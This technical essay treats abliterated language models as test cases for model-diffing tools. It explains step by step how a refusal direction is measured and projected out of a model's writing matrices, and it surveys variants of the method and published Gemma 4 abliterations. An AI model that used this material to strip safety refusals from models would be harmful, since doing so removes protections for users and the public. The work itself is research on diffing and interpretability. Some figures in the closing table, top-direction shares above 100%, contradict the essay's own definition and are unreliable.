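# Abliterated language models as a known-edit test for model-diffing tools

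## Why a documented weight edit can test model-diffing tools

Abliteration is an edit to a language model's weights that makes the model refuse fewer requests. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text. When developers publish the weights, anyone can download the model and alter it. Most published chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced this behaviour to one direction in a model's internal activity and described a change to the weights that removes it. Enthusiasts adopted the method, and Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, now hosts many abliterated copies of well-known models.

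Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related models. For most pairs, nobody can say whether a diffing tool's description of the change is correct. An abliterated model and its original (the instruction-tuned model before the edit, not the pretrained model) make a useful test because the difference between them is at least partly documented. If a tool fails to recover a documented edit, its descriptions of undocumented changes deserve little trust.

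### The residual stream and the matrices that write to it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

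Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. If m is the internal activity of one of these parts and W is its last matrix, the update is simply

new stream = old stream + Wm.

A matrix in W's position is a writing matrix. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, call such matrices "writers" and the matrices that take the stream as input "readers". In the Qwen3.5 models they studied, every layer has two writers, the attention output projection and the MLP down projection. Arditi and colleagues also count the embedding matrices as writing matrices, which supply the stream's starting value.

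A direction is a unit vector in residual stream space, and its dot product with the stream measures how much of that direction is present at a given moment. Researchers work with directions rather than single coordinates because the stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing the model's behaviour, so a concept has no reason to line up with any particular coordinate. But an edited copy inherits its original model's coordinates, so researchers can measure a direction in one model and look for it in the other.

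### Refusal as a trained behaviour

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction, called the refusal direction, that affects whether the model refuses. The models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions when this direction was removed from the residual stream, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too, including a request for the health benefits of yoga.

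The definition rests on intervention, which makes it stronger than a correlation between a vector and a behaviour, but it does not make the vector unique. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector at every layer and at several token positions, then chose one by its measured effects. Using a different source layer (the layer where the vector is measured) will generally give a somewhat different vector. Their weight edit subtracts from each writing matrix the part of its output along the chosen direction.

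### Taking a weight difference apart

The plainest comparison of two models is subtraction. For any matrix, the weight difference ΔW is the edited model's version minus the original model's version. The result can contain tens of millions of numbers, which nobody can interpret by looking at them. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into simple parts and orders them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

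Each part is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it has rank one. For a writing matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret v as a pattern of activity inside the layer, u as the direction the matrix adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ as the gain. Given internal activity m, the edited matrix therefore adds an extra σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + … to the stream. A rank-one edit has only the first term, so everything it adds or removes lies along u₁.

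The top-direction share measures how close a real difference comes to an exact rank-one edit. It is the largest squared σ value divided by the sum of all the squared σ values, which equals the squared size of ΔW (the sum of its squared entries). A hypothetical difference with σ values of 3, 1 and 1 has a top-direction share of 9/11, or about 82%, while an exact rank-one edit has a share of 100%. SVD can recover the line along which an edit acts, but not which way the edit points along that line, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves their product unchanged. Determining the sign requires other information.

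### Three things a tool can compare

Diffing tools work from weights, activations or outputs, and the choice limits what they can find.

Comparing weights requires no input text and covers every matrix, including those that matter only for rare prompts. But it also detects changes in how a model's parameters are arranged, even when they don't affect what the model computes. Petrowitsch and colleagues give the example of shuffling an MLP's hidden units together with the matrices that read and write them. This leaves the model's function unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. Abliteration doesn't shuffle units, so it is a favourable case for tools that compare weights.

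Comparing activations involves running both models on the same text and subtracting one set of internal vectors from the other, so the findings depend on the text. Comparing outputs requires only the models' answers or the probabilities they assign to next tokens. Where the answers alone suffice, this also works on models whose weights are secret. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools that use only answers, giving both models in a pair the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In one of the tools, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the program grouped the recurring ones into statements of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". Such tools can't detect a difference that never appears in an answer, so testing them on an abliterated model and its original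 requires some prompts that the original would refuse.

### The ground-truth problem

To judge whether a tool has correctly described the difference between two versions of a model, one has to know what the difference was. Kempf and colleagues note that such ground truth "is rarely available". Without it, a report that the new version is more cautious about medical questions may be plausible, and may even hold up on inspection, but it can't be marked right or wrong as an account of the difference.

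In one experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without inside knowledge of how they differed. Both tools reported that the newer release used more tables. A count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer release's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. The count validates that one finding, but as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge, their evaluation cannot detect changes that both tools missed.

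In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues knew what the tools should find. They used a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Neither tool found this. Both reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and less detailed answers, and one also reported more factual errors. These were real side effects of the training, so an evaluator who didn't know about the planted assumption would probably have counted the test as a success. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model had never expressed the assumption in response to their prompts, so no method that examined only its answers could have caught it.

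### Building a difference is easier than explaining one

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) define a diffing task called WeightDiffQA, in which a solver receives a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question in ordinary language about how the two differ, and must answer it. They observe that the inverse problem, constructing two models with a known relationship, is "much simpler". Testers therefore usually choose the answer first, make a pair of models that fits it, and then check whether a tool recovers it.

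They did this on a large scale because, they say, labelled differences are hard to find in practice. For one experiment they trained 4,760 small modifications, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an add-on that lets a modified model describe its own modification, and held back 100 for testing. Because they knew the correct answers, they could measure where the add-on succeeded and where it failed. On the Qwen3-4B model it scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming the hidden topic. On models trained on news stories, the same add-on scored 1.25, barely above the 1.00 they got by asking the model directly. A version of the add-on trained to report the secret code failed on all 100 test cases.

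In the same experiment, each of the 4,760 modifications was rank one by construction in every matrix it changed. A top-direction share near 100% therefore doesn't prove abliteration, since ordinary training can produce it when the trainer restricts the form of the update. The location of the changes can also help distinguish the two. Goel and colleagues modified matrices that read from the residual stream as well as matrices that write to it, whereas the edit of Arditi and colleagues changes only the writing matrices.

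### Pairs that testers build and pairs that they find

A tester who builds a pair of models controls the change between them and can record every step. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the inventors of earlier diffing methods each evaluated them on models they had made themselves and with their own measures, so the published scores cannot be compared directly.

The models may also make the test too easy. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking. An AI agent with access to activation differences identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. The training left strong traces in the activation differences because it was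 so uniform. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. High scores on such models may therefore not reliably predict how well a tool works on the models people use.

With most planted behaviours, the tester also has no specification of how the weights should change. Someone who trains a model to assume a female user, for example, specifies the behaviour and leaves the weights to the training process. The makers of an abliterated model instead specify an operation on particular matrices, and the behaviour follows. An abliterated model can therefore test a claim about weights directly. However, few ordinary changes to a model have so simple a form, so recovering this edit is an easy test, and failure would be more informative than success.

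Most abliterated models come from a hub, so the tester did not choose the edit or how it was recorded. Records on hubs are often poor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) manually checked 500 cards and found that about 80% gave no insight into the training process. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that some information, including limitations, was sparse or missing.

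Even the identity of the original model can be uncertain, a problem that *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls "lineage mirages". In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) could establish a unique parent model under strict rules in only 56 of 200 audited cases, although they could name the model family in 158. They chose the cases to calibrate their method, so these proportions may not hold for the hub as a whole. The uncertainty is still a serious problem for a diffing test, because subtracting the wrong original model gives a ΔW that mixes the edit with unrelated changes.

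An "abliterated" label doesn't prove that the uploader abliterated the model. For *Gemma4-e4b-abliterlitics*, a forensic comparison on Hugging Face, DreamFast collected 23 altered copies of Google's Gemma 4 E4B as abliterated variants. DreamFast found that 16 were abliterations, three were abliterations with further fine-tuning, and four were something else. Two uploads with different names had identical weights, so a count of uploads can overstate the number of independent cases.

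### Four kinds of knowledge about an edit

Calling an abliterated model a "known" edit is too imprecise, because a tester may know only some of the following: the kind of operation, its settings, the direction itself and the effects on behaviour. The model card for huihui-ai's *Huihui-Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated*, a popular edit of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates these gaps.

| Kind of knowledge | What a tester can check with it | On huihui-ai's card |
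|---|---|---|
| Operation | Whether the difference has the expected form and lies in writing matrices | Abliteration, with a link to a script |
| Settings: source layer, edited layers, strength | Whether a tool finds the right layers and the right size of change | Absent |
| Direction | Whether the recovered vector matches the one removed, up to sign | Absent |
| Effects on behaviour | Whether a tool's description of the changed behaviour is true and complete | A general warning about reduced safety filtering, no test results |

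Outsiders can infer some of the missing details. The LessWrong post *I bet abliteration's cost was sloppy implementation* (2026) takes the settings of this edit from the public script and compares the edit with an abliteration of the same model made and documented for this purpose. Inferred settings are good evidence only if the uploader ran the script unchanged. The release *Qwen3.8 27B abliterated cvec* is better documented and gives the edited layers, the number of matrices (126), the average relative size of the change and the exact revision of the original model.

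Uploaders seldom need to publish the direction vector, since the edited weights are enough to run the model. A tester can extract the vector from ΔW by SVD and use it to score a tool that works from activations. Using it to score a tool that works from weights would be circular, because the answer key and the tool's answer would come from the same subtraction. An independent key requires either the uploader's own vector or a fresh measurement on the original model, and the measurement requires knowing the source layer. The edit's effects on behaviour can't be listed in advance from the matrices, so a tester has to run the model to measure them. The published cases test how many of the four kinds of knowledge hold for a real abliterated model, and a diffing tool can be scored only on those that do.

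## The original edit and what a weight comparison should recover

Arditi and colleagues made their edit by measuring a direction and applying an exact projection. Repeating the measurement with other prompts will give a slightly different direction, but once the direction is chosen, it and the original weights determine every number in the weight change ΔW. A tester can therefore calculate what a correct weight comparison must find before running either model.

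### Measuring the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For every layer and each of these token positions, they computed

r = (mean vector for harmful instructions) − (mean vector for harmless instructions).

This difference-in-means vector points from the model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful ones. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five positions has 160 candidates.

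They tested the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions. They chose the candidate whose removal most lowered the model's tendency to refuse harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only encode an output token such as "I", which begins many refusals. Removing that direction would block the word without changing whatever leads the model to refuse.

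The selected refusal vectors came from widely different layers, such as layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Nine of the 13 came from the last token before the answer, and the other four came from earlier positions. The Llama 3 70B vector barely met the requirement that adding it cause refusals, scoring 0.126 against a cutoff of zero, while the Llama 3 8B vector scored 7.681. Arditi and colleagues say that their method relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and they present the result as an existence proof. A diffing test should therefore look for the vector that the editor removed, even if it isn't the best refusal direction for that model.

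To score the edited behaviour, they searched the answers for stock refusal phrases and asked Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, whether each answer was safe. They needed both checks because an answer can avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing harmful, or can open with an apology and then comply. These tests removed r from the model's activations while it ran and left the weights unchanged, so the results apply to an abliterated model only because of a short proof that editing the weights has the same effect.

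### From a running intervention to a weight edit

Let r now have length one. Removing r from a stream vector x means replacing x with x − r(rᵀx), where rᵀx is the amount of r in x. Arditi and colleagues did this after every addition to the stream. Their weight edit replaces each writing matrix W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

so that the matrix has nothing along r left to add.

The proof follows one addition. Suppose that the stream holds x and a layer adds Wm. Removing r from the sum gives

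x − r(rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)m.

If earlier edits have removed r from x, then rᵀx is zero and the second term vanishes. This leaves x + W′m, the same result as with the edited matrix. The argument starts at the embedding and repeats at each later addition, so the two interventions agree throughout the model.

The equivalence depends on three conditions. The edit must cover everything that writes to the residual stream, which for Arditi and colleagues includes the embedding matrices and any output biases. It must be applied at full strength, and nothing may alter a matrix's output before it reaches the stream.

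Many later editors relax the first condition. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 edited copies of ten models with an automated tool called Heretic. Heretic changes the attention output projection and the MLP down projection but leaves the embedding alone, so the stream still carries whatever r the embedding supplies. A weight comparison can detect this without running the model, because the original and edited models have identical embedding matrices.

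### The answer key

Editors often scale the subtraction by a strength λ. The weight difference is then

ΔW = −λ r(rᵀW),

and what follows is derivation from this formula, with no measurement involved. The expression is a column vector, r, times a row vector, rᵀW, so ΔW has rank one and a top-direction share of 100%. SVD must return u₁ = r or −r, a single nonzero σ equal to λ times the length of rᵀW, and a v₁ parallel to Wᵀr.

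Neither SVD nor any other method that uses only the weights can recover the sign of r, because replacing r with −r in the formula gives the same edited matrix. A tester who needs the sign has to run the original model, for instance to see which way its activations move along r when it refuses. The length of the difference-in-means vector can't be recovered either, because the editor rescales the vector to length one before the subtraction.

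The edit's strength, λ, can be recovered from the weights. Multiplying the formula by rᵀ gives rᵀΔW = −λ(rᵀW), so the two row vectors lie along the same line, and the ratio of their lengths gives the size of λ. λ is positive if they point in opposite directions, meaning the edit subtracted the component along r, and negative if they point the same way, meaning the edit added to it. Flipping r flips both row vectors, so this works even though the sign of r is unknown. The edited matrix writes 1 − λ times as much along r as the original did. A λ of 1 removes the component entirely, a λ between 0 and 1 leaves part of it, and a λ above 1 makes the matrix write along r with the opposite sign.

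The condition on v₁ is the most useful part of the key because abliteration ties the row vector to the original matrix. Given u₁ and W, the tester can compute Wᵀu₁ and compare it with v₁. Two unrelated vectors with n entries have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, so an accidental match is very unlikely in a matrix with thousands of columns. A rank-one edit can in general pair any column vector with any row vector. The training of Goel and colleagues' rank-one modifications, for example, did not tie the row vector to the original matrix.

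This test also shows which side of the matrix was edited. Projecting r out of a matrix's input would give ΔW = −λ(Wr)rᵀ, with r on the right instead of the left. Mismatched dimensions usually prevent this mistake in a rectangular matrix, but many attention output projections are square, so software accepts r on either side. Young audited one public abliteration program and found that it edited square attention output projections in the wrong space. Weights made with such a program would fail a test based on the documented formula because of an error in the edit, not in the diffing tool. Libraries also commonly store an embedding matrix with one row per token, which puts the stream dimension on the right even when the edit is correct, so the tester has to transpose the matrix first.

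Passing all of these checks proves that someone projected a direction out of the matrix's output, but not that the direction is related to refusal. The same formula could remove a direction for politeness or for French. Linking the direction to refusal requires evidence from the model's activations or answers.

### A worked example

A matrix with three outputs and two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Take

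r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and W = [[1, 2], [3, 1], [0, 2]].

The amount written along r is rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (3, 2). Subtracting r times this row at full strength gives

W′ = [[−0.8, 0.8], [0.6, −0.6], [0, 2]].

The third row hasn't changed, because r has no third component. A tester who has only W and W′ computes

ΔW = [[−1.8, −1.2], [−2.4, −1.6], [0, 0]].

Each row of ΔW is a multiple of (3, 2), so the rank is one. The squared entries add up to 13, so the only nonzero singular value is √13, or about 3.61. Up to sign, SVD returns (0.6, 0.8, 0) as the column vector and (3, 2)/√13 as the row vector. The row vector is proportional to Wᵀr, as the formula requires. To find the strength, the tester compares rᵀΔW = (−3, −2) with rᵀW = (3, 2), which gives λ = 1. As a final check, rᵀW′ = (0, 0).

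Suppose the edit had instead subtracted r times the row (2, −3). That difference also has rank one, a singular value of √13 and r as its column vector, so a tool that reported only those three facts could not distinguish the two edits. But the row test fails completely, because (2, −3) is perpendicular to (3, 2). The altered matrix still writes (1, 5) along r, so this edit changes when the matrix writes along r without stopping it from doing so.

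### How large the edit should be

In a real model, the edit is small compared with the matrix. If a matrix wrote equally strongly in all d directions of the residual stream, where d is the stream's width, each direction would account for 1/d of the matrix's squared size. Removing one direction at full strength would then give a ΔW that is 1/√d the size of W, or about 1.6% at a width of 3,840.

The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is again 0.016 at this width. The two figures match because each measures how much of something spread evenly over d dimensions falls along one of them. A cosine of 0.1 between a recovered vector and the true one is therefore about six standard deviations above chance, but it would still be a poor recovery.

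Both figures assume an even spread across directions, which real models don't have. A matrix will change by more than 1/√d if it writes heavily along r, and by less if it hardly uses r. In the worked example, the rows of W happen to line up with r, so the relative change is √(13/19), or 83%, compared with the even-spread estimate of 58% for three dimensions. Measured activation vectors can also agree by more than chance for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Projected Abliteration* (Lai, 2025), a Hugging Face article, reports that a few extreme values made the harmful and harmless means look artificially similar in Google's Gemma 3 12B. A tester who compares a recovered vector with a freshly measured one should therefore also compare the recovered vector with some unrelated directions from the same model, in addition to using the random baseline.

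The edit is small and highly regular. Subtracting r times a row usually changes almost every entry of a matrix, so a tool that counts changed weights would report changes nearly everywhere. But anyone with the original model can reconstruct the full edit from r and one strength per matrix. For a width of 3,840 and 100 edited matrices, that is 3,940 numbers, while the matrices contain billions.

### Agreement between matrices

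If the editor used one direction for every edit, u₁ must be the same for every edited matrix, up to sign. The row vectors will differ because each depends on its own W. A tester can check all the matrices together by placing their differences side by side in one wide matrix. That matrix has rank one if the edits share a single direction and rank two if they use two.

Agreement across layers is much stronger evidence than a high top-direction share in any one matrix. Separate rank-one updates would not generally share a column vector across dozens of layers, and at a width of 3,840, even one chance match with a cosine near 1 is practically impossible.

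Disagreement is harder to interpret, because several documented editing procedures use more than one vector. Heretic can apply a single direction everywhere or give each layer its own. The single direction may blend the measurements from two neighbouring layers, in which case the recovered vector will match neither exactly. The edit strength, λ, can also vary by layer. In Young's experiments, it peaked at one layer and fell linearly on either side, with separate profiles for the attention and MLP matrices and no edit beyond a set distance from the peak. The tester can detect this variation by recovering λ separately for each matrix and plotting it against depth. A tent-shaped profile would be good evidence of this kind of tool, and the layers where it reaches zero would mark the boundary of the edit.

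Recovered directions can even correct the editor's account. In *Projected Abliteration*, Lai describes measuring Gemma 3 12B at layers 23 and 29, then applying the layer 23 measurement to layers 11 to 23 and the layer 29 measurement to layers 24 to 41. A follow-up article, *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (Lai, 2025), again names layers 23 and 29 as the sources. But when a reader later asked about the final model, Lai wrote in the comments that the measurement appeared to have come from layer 29 alone, and regretted not taking better notes. If both measurements went into the model, the recovered directions should fall into two groups, split between layers 23 and 24. If only one did, there should be no such split.

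### Editors who change the direction first

Many variants of abliteration keep the projection and alter the vector. *Projected Abliteration* starts from the difference-in-means vector and subtracts the part that lies along the mean harmless activation. If h is that mean, rescaled to length one, the new vector is

r − (r·h)h.

Lai argues that the discarded part reflects how the model represents ordinary helpful behaviour, which an editor has no reason to disturb. The developer of another abliteration tool disputed this in a comment under the article, pointing out that a model in training sees helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones, so it has no opportunity to learn a difference between refusing and merely not complying.

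A weight comparison doesn't require settling that argument. After rescaling, the new vector replaces r in the formula, and ΔW still has rank one, but the comparison should now recover the new vector instead of r. If c is the cosine between r and h, the cosine between the old and new vectors is √(1 − c²), or 0.87 when c is 0.5 or −0.5. In that case, a tester who scored a perfect weight comparison against the ordinary difference-in-means vector would report a cosine of 0.87 and might blame the tool. The tester can identify the variant by checking whether the recovered vector is perpendicular to h, which an unmodified difference-in-means vector generally isn't.

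When the "biprojected" version applies a direction measured at one layer to another layer, it also removes the direction's component along the second layer's harmless mean, so each edited layer gets a slightly different vector. The directions recovered from the attention and MLP matrices within a layer should still match closely, while those from layers far apart may match less well, even though they share a source layer.

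*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) applies the same idea to a set of directions that represent abilities and styles the editor wants to protect. It uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, to estimate the part of the refusal vector that these directions predict, then subtracts it. The usual rank-one update is then made with the cleaned vector. Because the penalty keeps the regression from removing the predictable part completely, the cleaned vector will be only roughly perpendicular to the protected directions. A tester would need the full set of directions and the size of the penalty to compute the expected vector exactly.

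Even without any such cleaning, details of the measurement affect r. For Gemma 3 12B, Lai clipped extreme activation values before averaging them, and measured on a copy of the model compressed to four bits per weight before editing the full-precision version. On a different 12-billion-parameter model, directions measured at the two precisions diverged only mildly. Omitting the clipping could change r more, since Lai found that without it the edited Gemma model no longer produced grammatical text.

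### Restoring the row norms

Ordinary abliteration changes the length of a matrix's rows. In the worked example, the first row shrinks from √5 to about 1.13 and the second from √10 to about 0.85. *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* avoids this because the model's later normalisation steps were trained on activity of a certain scale. The method divides each row by its length, subtracts the refusal component from the rescaled matrix, restores every row to length one, and multiplies the rows by their original lengths.

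Lai describes this as a rank-one modification, and that is true of the subtraction. The final difference, however, generally has a higher rank. Write M for the diagonal matrix of original row lengths, so that M⁻¹W is the rescaled matrix. Leaving out the step that restores the rows to length one, the difference would be

−λ(Mr)(rᵀM⁻¹W).

This has rank one, but its column vector is Mr instead of r. Restoring the lengths then multiplies each row by its own factor, which adds a remainder of higher rank.

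The remainder is small when r is spread evenly over the d coordinates, so that each component is about 1/√d. For rows with no strong pattern of overlap, the overlap between a rescaled row and the vector being subtracted is also about 1/√d. Each row's length therefore changes by a fraction of about 1/d, the product of the two. Adding the squares of these changes over d rows and taking the square root gives a remainder of about 1/√d relative to the rank-one part. At a width of 3,840, the top-direction share would still be around 99.97%, so that share alone can hardly distinguish this variant from the original edit.

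The column vector differs more. If the row lengths vary by 20% around their mean and are unrelated to r, the cosine between Mr and r is 0.98. If they vary by 50%, it is 0.89. Because each matrix has its own row lengths, the raw column vectors will also differ from one another. A tester can correct for this by dividing each row of W and ΔW by the original row length before running the tests from the answer key. The recovered vectors should then align again, apart from the small remainder. A simpler check is to compare row lengths before and after the edit, since this variant leaves them unchanged and the original edit doesn't.

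It also follows that the norm-preserving edit generally leaves some writing along r, even at full strength, because the final multiplication by M tilts the rows that the subtraction had balanced. In the small example, it gives approximately

W′ = [[−0.83, 2.07], [1.18, −2.93], [0, 2]],

which writes (0.44, −1.10) along r where the original edit writes nothing. The top-direction share of the difference is 87%, far below the figure for a wide model, because in three dimensions r cannot be spread thinly.

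The remainder matters when r is concentrated in a few coordinates. In the extreme case, r lies along a single coordinate and the subtraction only shortens one row. Restoring that row's length then undoes the edit completely for any strength below 1. At a strength of 1, the row becomes zero and its direction is lost. Real refusal directions are not that extreme, but the outliers in Gemma 3 12B are a reason to check the spread of r before assuming the remainder is negligible.

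The rank of an edit also depends on the software used. When Young's edits restore row norms, they store the change as an approximation with rank at most three for one direction and six for several, so they omit part of the change that the exact procedure makes. The ordinary single-direction edits in the same study have rank at most one, and an unrelated method that fits each matrix by optimisation reaches rank 50. Ignoring rounding in the saved weights, counting the nonzero singular values of the weight difference can therefore help identify which method an uploader used.

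### When a normalisation step follows the matrix

Some models normalise the output of a writing matrix before adding it to the residual stream. The normalisation divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain. Young identifies this design in Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, and points out that ordinary abliteration is incomplete in these models.

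A three-dimensional example shows why. The vector (−0.8, 0.6, 0) is perpendicular to r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so an edited matrix can produce it. If the gains are 1, 2 and 1, the stream receives a multiple of (−0.8, 1.2, 0), whose dot product with r is 0.48. The gains have restored some of the component that the edit removed, which can't happen when all the gains are equal.

A weight comparison will still recover r perfectly from such a model, because ΔW depends only on the matrix. But it doesn't follow that the model no longer writes along r. If an activation-based tool finds a remaining refusal component in the edited model of one of these pairs, a tester should therefore not count that as an error.

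Young also made a corrected version for the four models with this design. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains. The stream's component along r depends on the matrix output through the vector b = Gr, so the corrected edit makes the matrix's output perpendicular to b instead of r. Before the row lengths are restored, its formula is

ΔW = −λ a(bᵀW), with bᵀa = 1.

This still has rank one, but the column vector is a, and the row vector is parallel to Wᵀb instead of Wᵀa. A tester who expected the original edit would see the row test fail and the column vectors disagree between matrices, because each normalisation step has its own gains. But the published weights include these gains, so the tester can use them in Young's formula for a to compute the column vector that any proposed r should produce in each matrix, then compare it with the recovered one. Young confirmed numerically that the corrected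 weights satisfy the intended equation, but did not measure how much of the refusal component remained in the running models.

Another variant, which Young describes, changes only the row vector so that the edit has no effect on a chosen set of inputs, such as those produced by harmless prompts. If P is the projection that removes those inputs, the difference becomes −λ r(rᵀW)P. The rank is still one and SVD still returns r on the left, but the row vector no longer has a component along the protected inputs. Its cosine with Wᵀr gives the fraction of the original row vector's length that remains.

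The table collects these predictions for a single matrix, with r standing for the vector that the editor started from.

| Edit | Column vector from SVD, up to sign | Row vector, up to sign and length | Rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, any strength | r | Wᵀr | 1 |
| Harmless part removed from r | s = r − (r·h)h, rescaled | Wᵀs | 1 |
| Row lengths restored | Close to Mr, rescaled | Close to WᵀM⁻¹r | 1, plus a small remainder |
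| Corrected for gains, before restoring row lengths | a, rescaled | WᵀGr | 1 |
| Restricted to unprotected inputs | r | PWᵀr | 1 |

### Models with many experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Each expert has its own down projection, so the layer has many MLP writing matrices instead of one. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed a refusal direction from the residual stream of one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while it ran. To get the same effect by changing weights, an editor would have to remove that direction from every expert's down projection and from the other writing matrices.

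The same algebra applies to each expert. If expert e has matrix Wₑ, the edit changes it by −λ r(rᵀWₑ), a rank-one matrix with the same column vector r for every expert. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, so its component along r shrinks by the same factor whichever experts the router picks. An edit that missed some experts would shrink this component for some tokens but not others. A weight comparison covers every expert, while tests of the model's answers might not reveal the omission if the prompts rarely activated the missed experts.

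The rank a tool measures depends on how it arranges the experts. Model files often store all the experts of a layer in one three-dimensional array, which a tool has to flatten before it can apply SVD. If the experts' differences are placed side by side, they form a matrix of rank one because they share their column vector. If they are stacked on top of each other, the matrix has rank one only if their row vectors are parallel, and its rank can be as high as the number of experts. With 32 experts whose row vectors were equally long and mutually perpendicular, the top-direction share would fall to 1/32, or about 3%, which would make a simple edit look complicated.

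Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured the direction differently from the 2024 work, because reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B write a chain of thought before they answer. They contrasted prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, and averaged activations over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. To measure r independently for a reasoning model, a tester must therefore know which tokens the editor averaged over, as well as the source layer.

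Removing the direction reduced refusals in the four reasoning models tested, but less reliably than in the earlier chat models. The projection formula is the same for both kinds of model, so a weight comparison could recover r exactly from an abliterated reasoning model even if it still refuses many requests.

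## Published abliterations of two Gemma 4 models, compared matrix by matrix

DreamFast's comparison of altered Gemma 4 E4B models is part of Abliterlitics, a project that subtracts an original model from its published abliterations one weight matrix at a time. Two of the project's comparisons, from July and August 2026, cover 23 altered copies of Gemma 4 E4B and ten abliterations of the larger Gemma 4 12B. They consist mostly of averages but are detailed enough to check several of the answer key's predictions against real uploads.

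### Ten edits of Gemma 4 12B

Gemma 4 12B has 48 layers and a residual stream 3,840 numbers wide. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers ten abliterations of it, chosen for popularity and recency, and two small trained adapters. The toolkit works on tensors (stored arrays of weights, such as matrices or vectors) and applies SVD to each difference.

The table gives averages over the tensors that each editor changed. The relative edit is the size of ΔW divided by the size of W. The effective rank is the number of rank-one parts needed to reach 90% of the squared size of ΔW. Each name is short for the name of the uploader or the program.

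| Variant | Tensors changed, of 666 | Layers changed | Relative edit | Effective rank | Top-direction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| huihui | 12 | 6 | 0.022 | 1.0 | 100.5% |
| llmfan46 | 16 | 16 | 0.035 | 1.0 | 96.6% |
| prithiv | 56 | 33 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 100.2% |
| abliterix | 58 | 31 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 98.7% |
| apostate | 60 | 30 | 0.016 | 10.5 | 79.3% |
| trevorjs | 66 | 33 | 0.017 | 1.0 | 100.1% |
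| coder3101 | 86 | 43 | 0.019 | 8.7 | 57.6% |
| obliteratus | 144 | 21 | 0.026 | 8.2 | 18.9% |
| jwest33 | 329 | 48 | 0.009 | 5.4 | 94.4% |
| openyourmind | 620 | 48 | 0.008 | 10.6 | 60.1% |

Abliterlitics classes five of the ten as clean rank-one edits: huihui, llmfan46, prithiv, abliterix and trevorjs. It classes jwest33 as "near-rank-1" and the other four as broad or multi-directional. So a tester who expects one rank-one change per matrix will be right only about half the time, even among models that really are abliterated.

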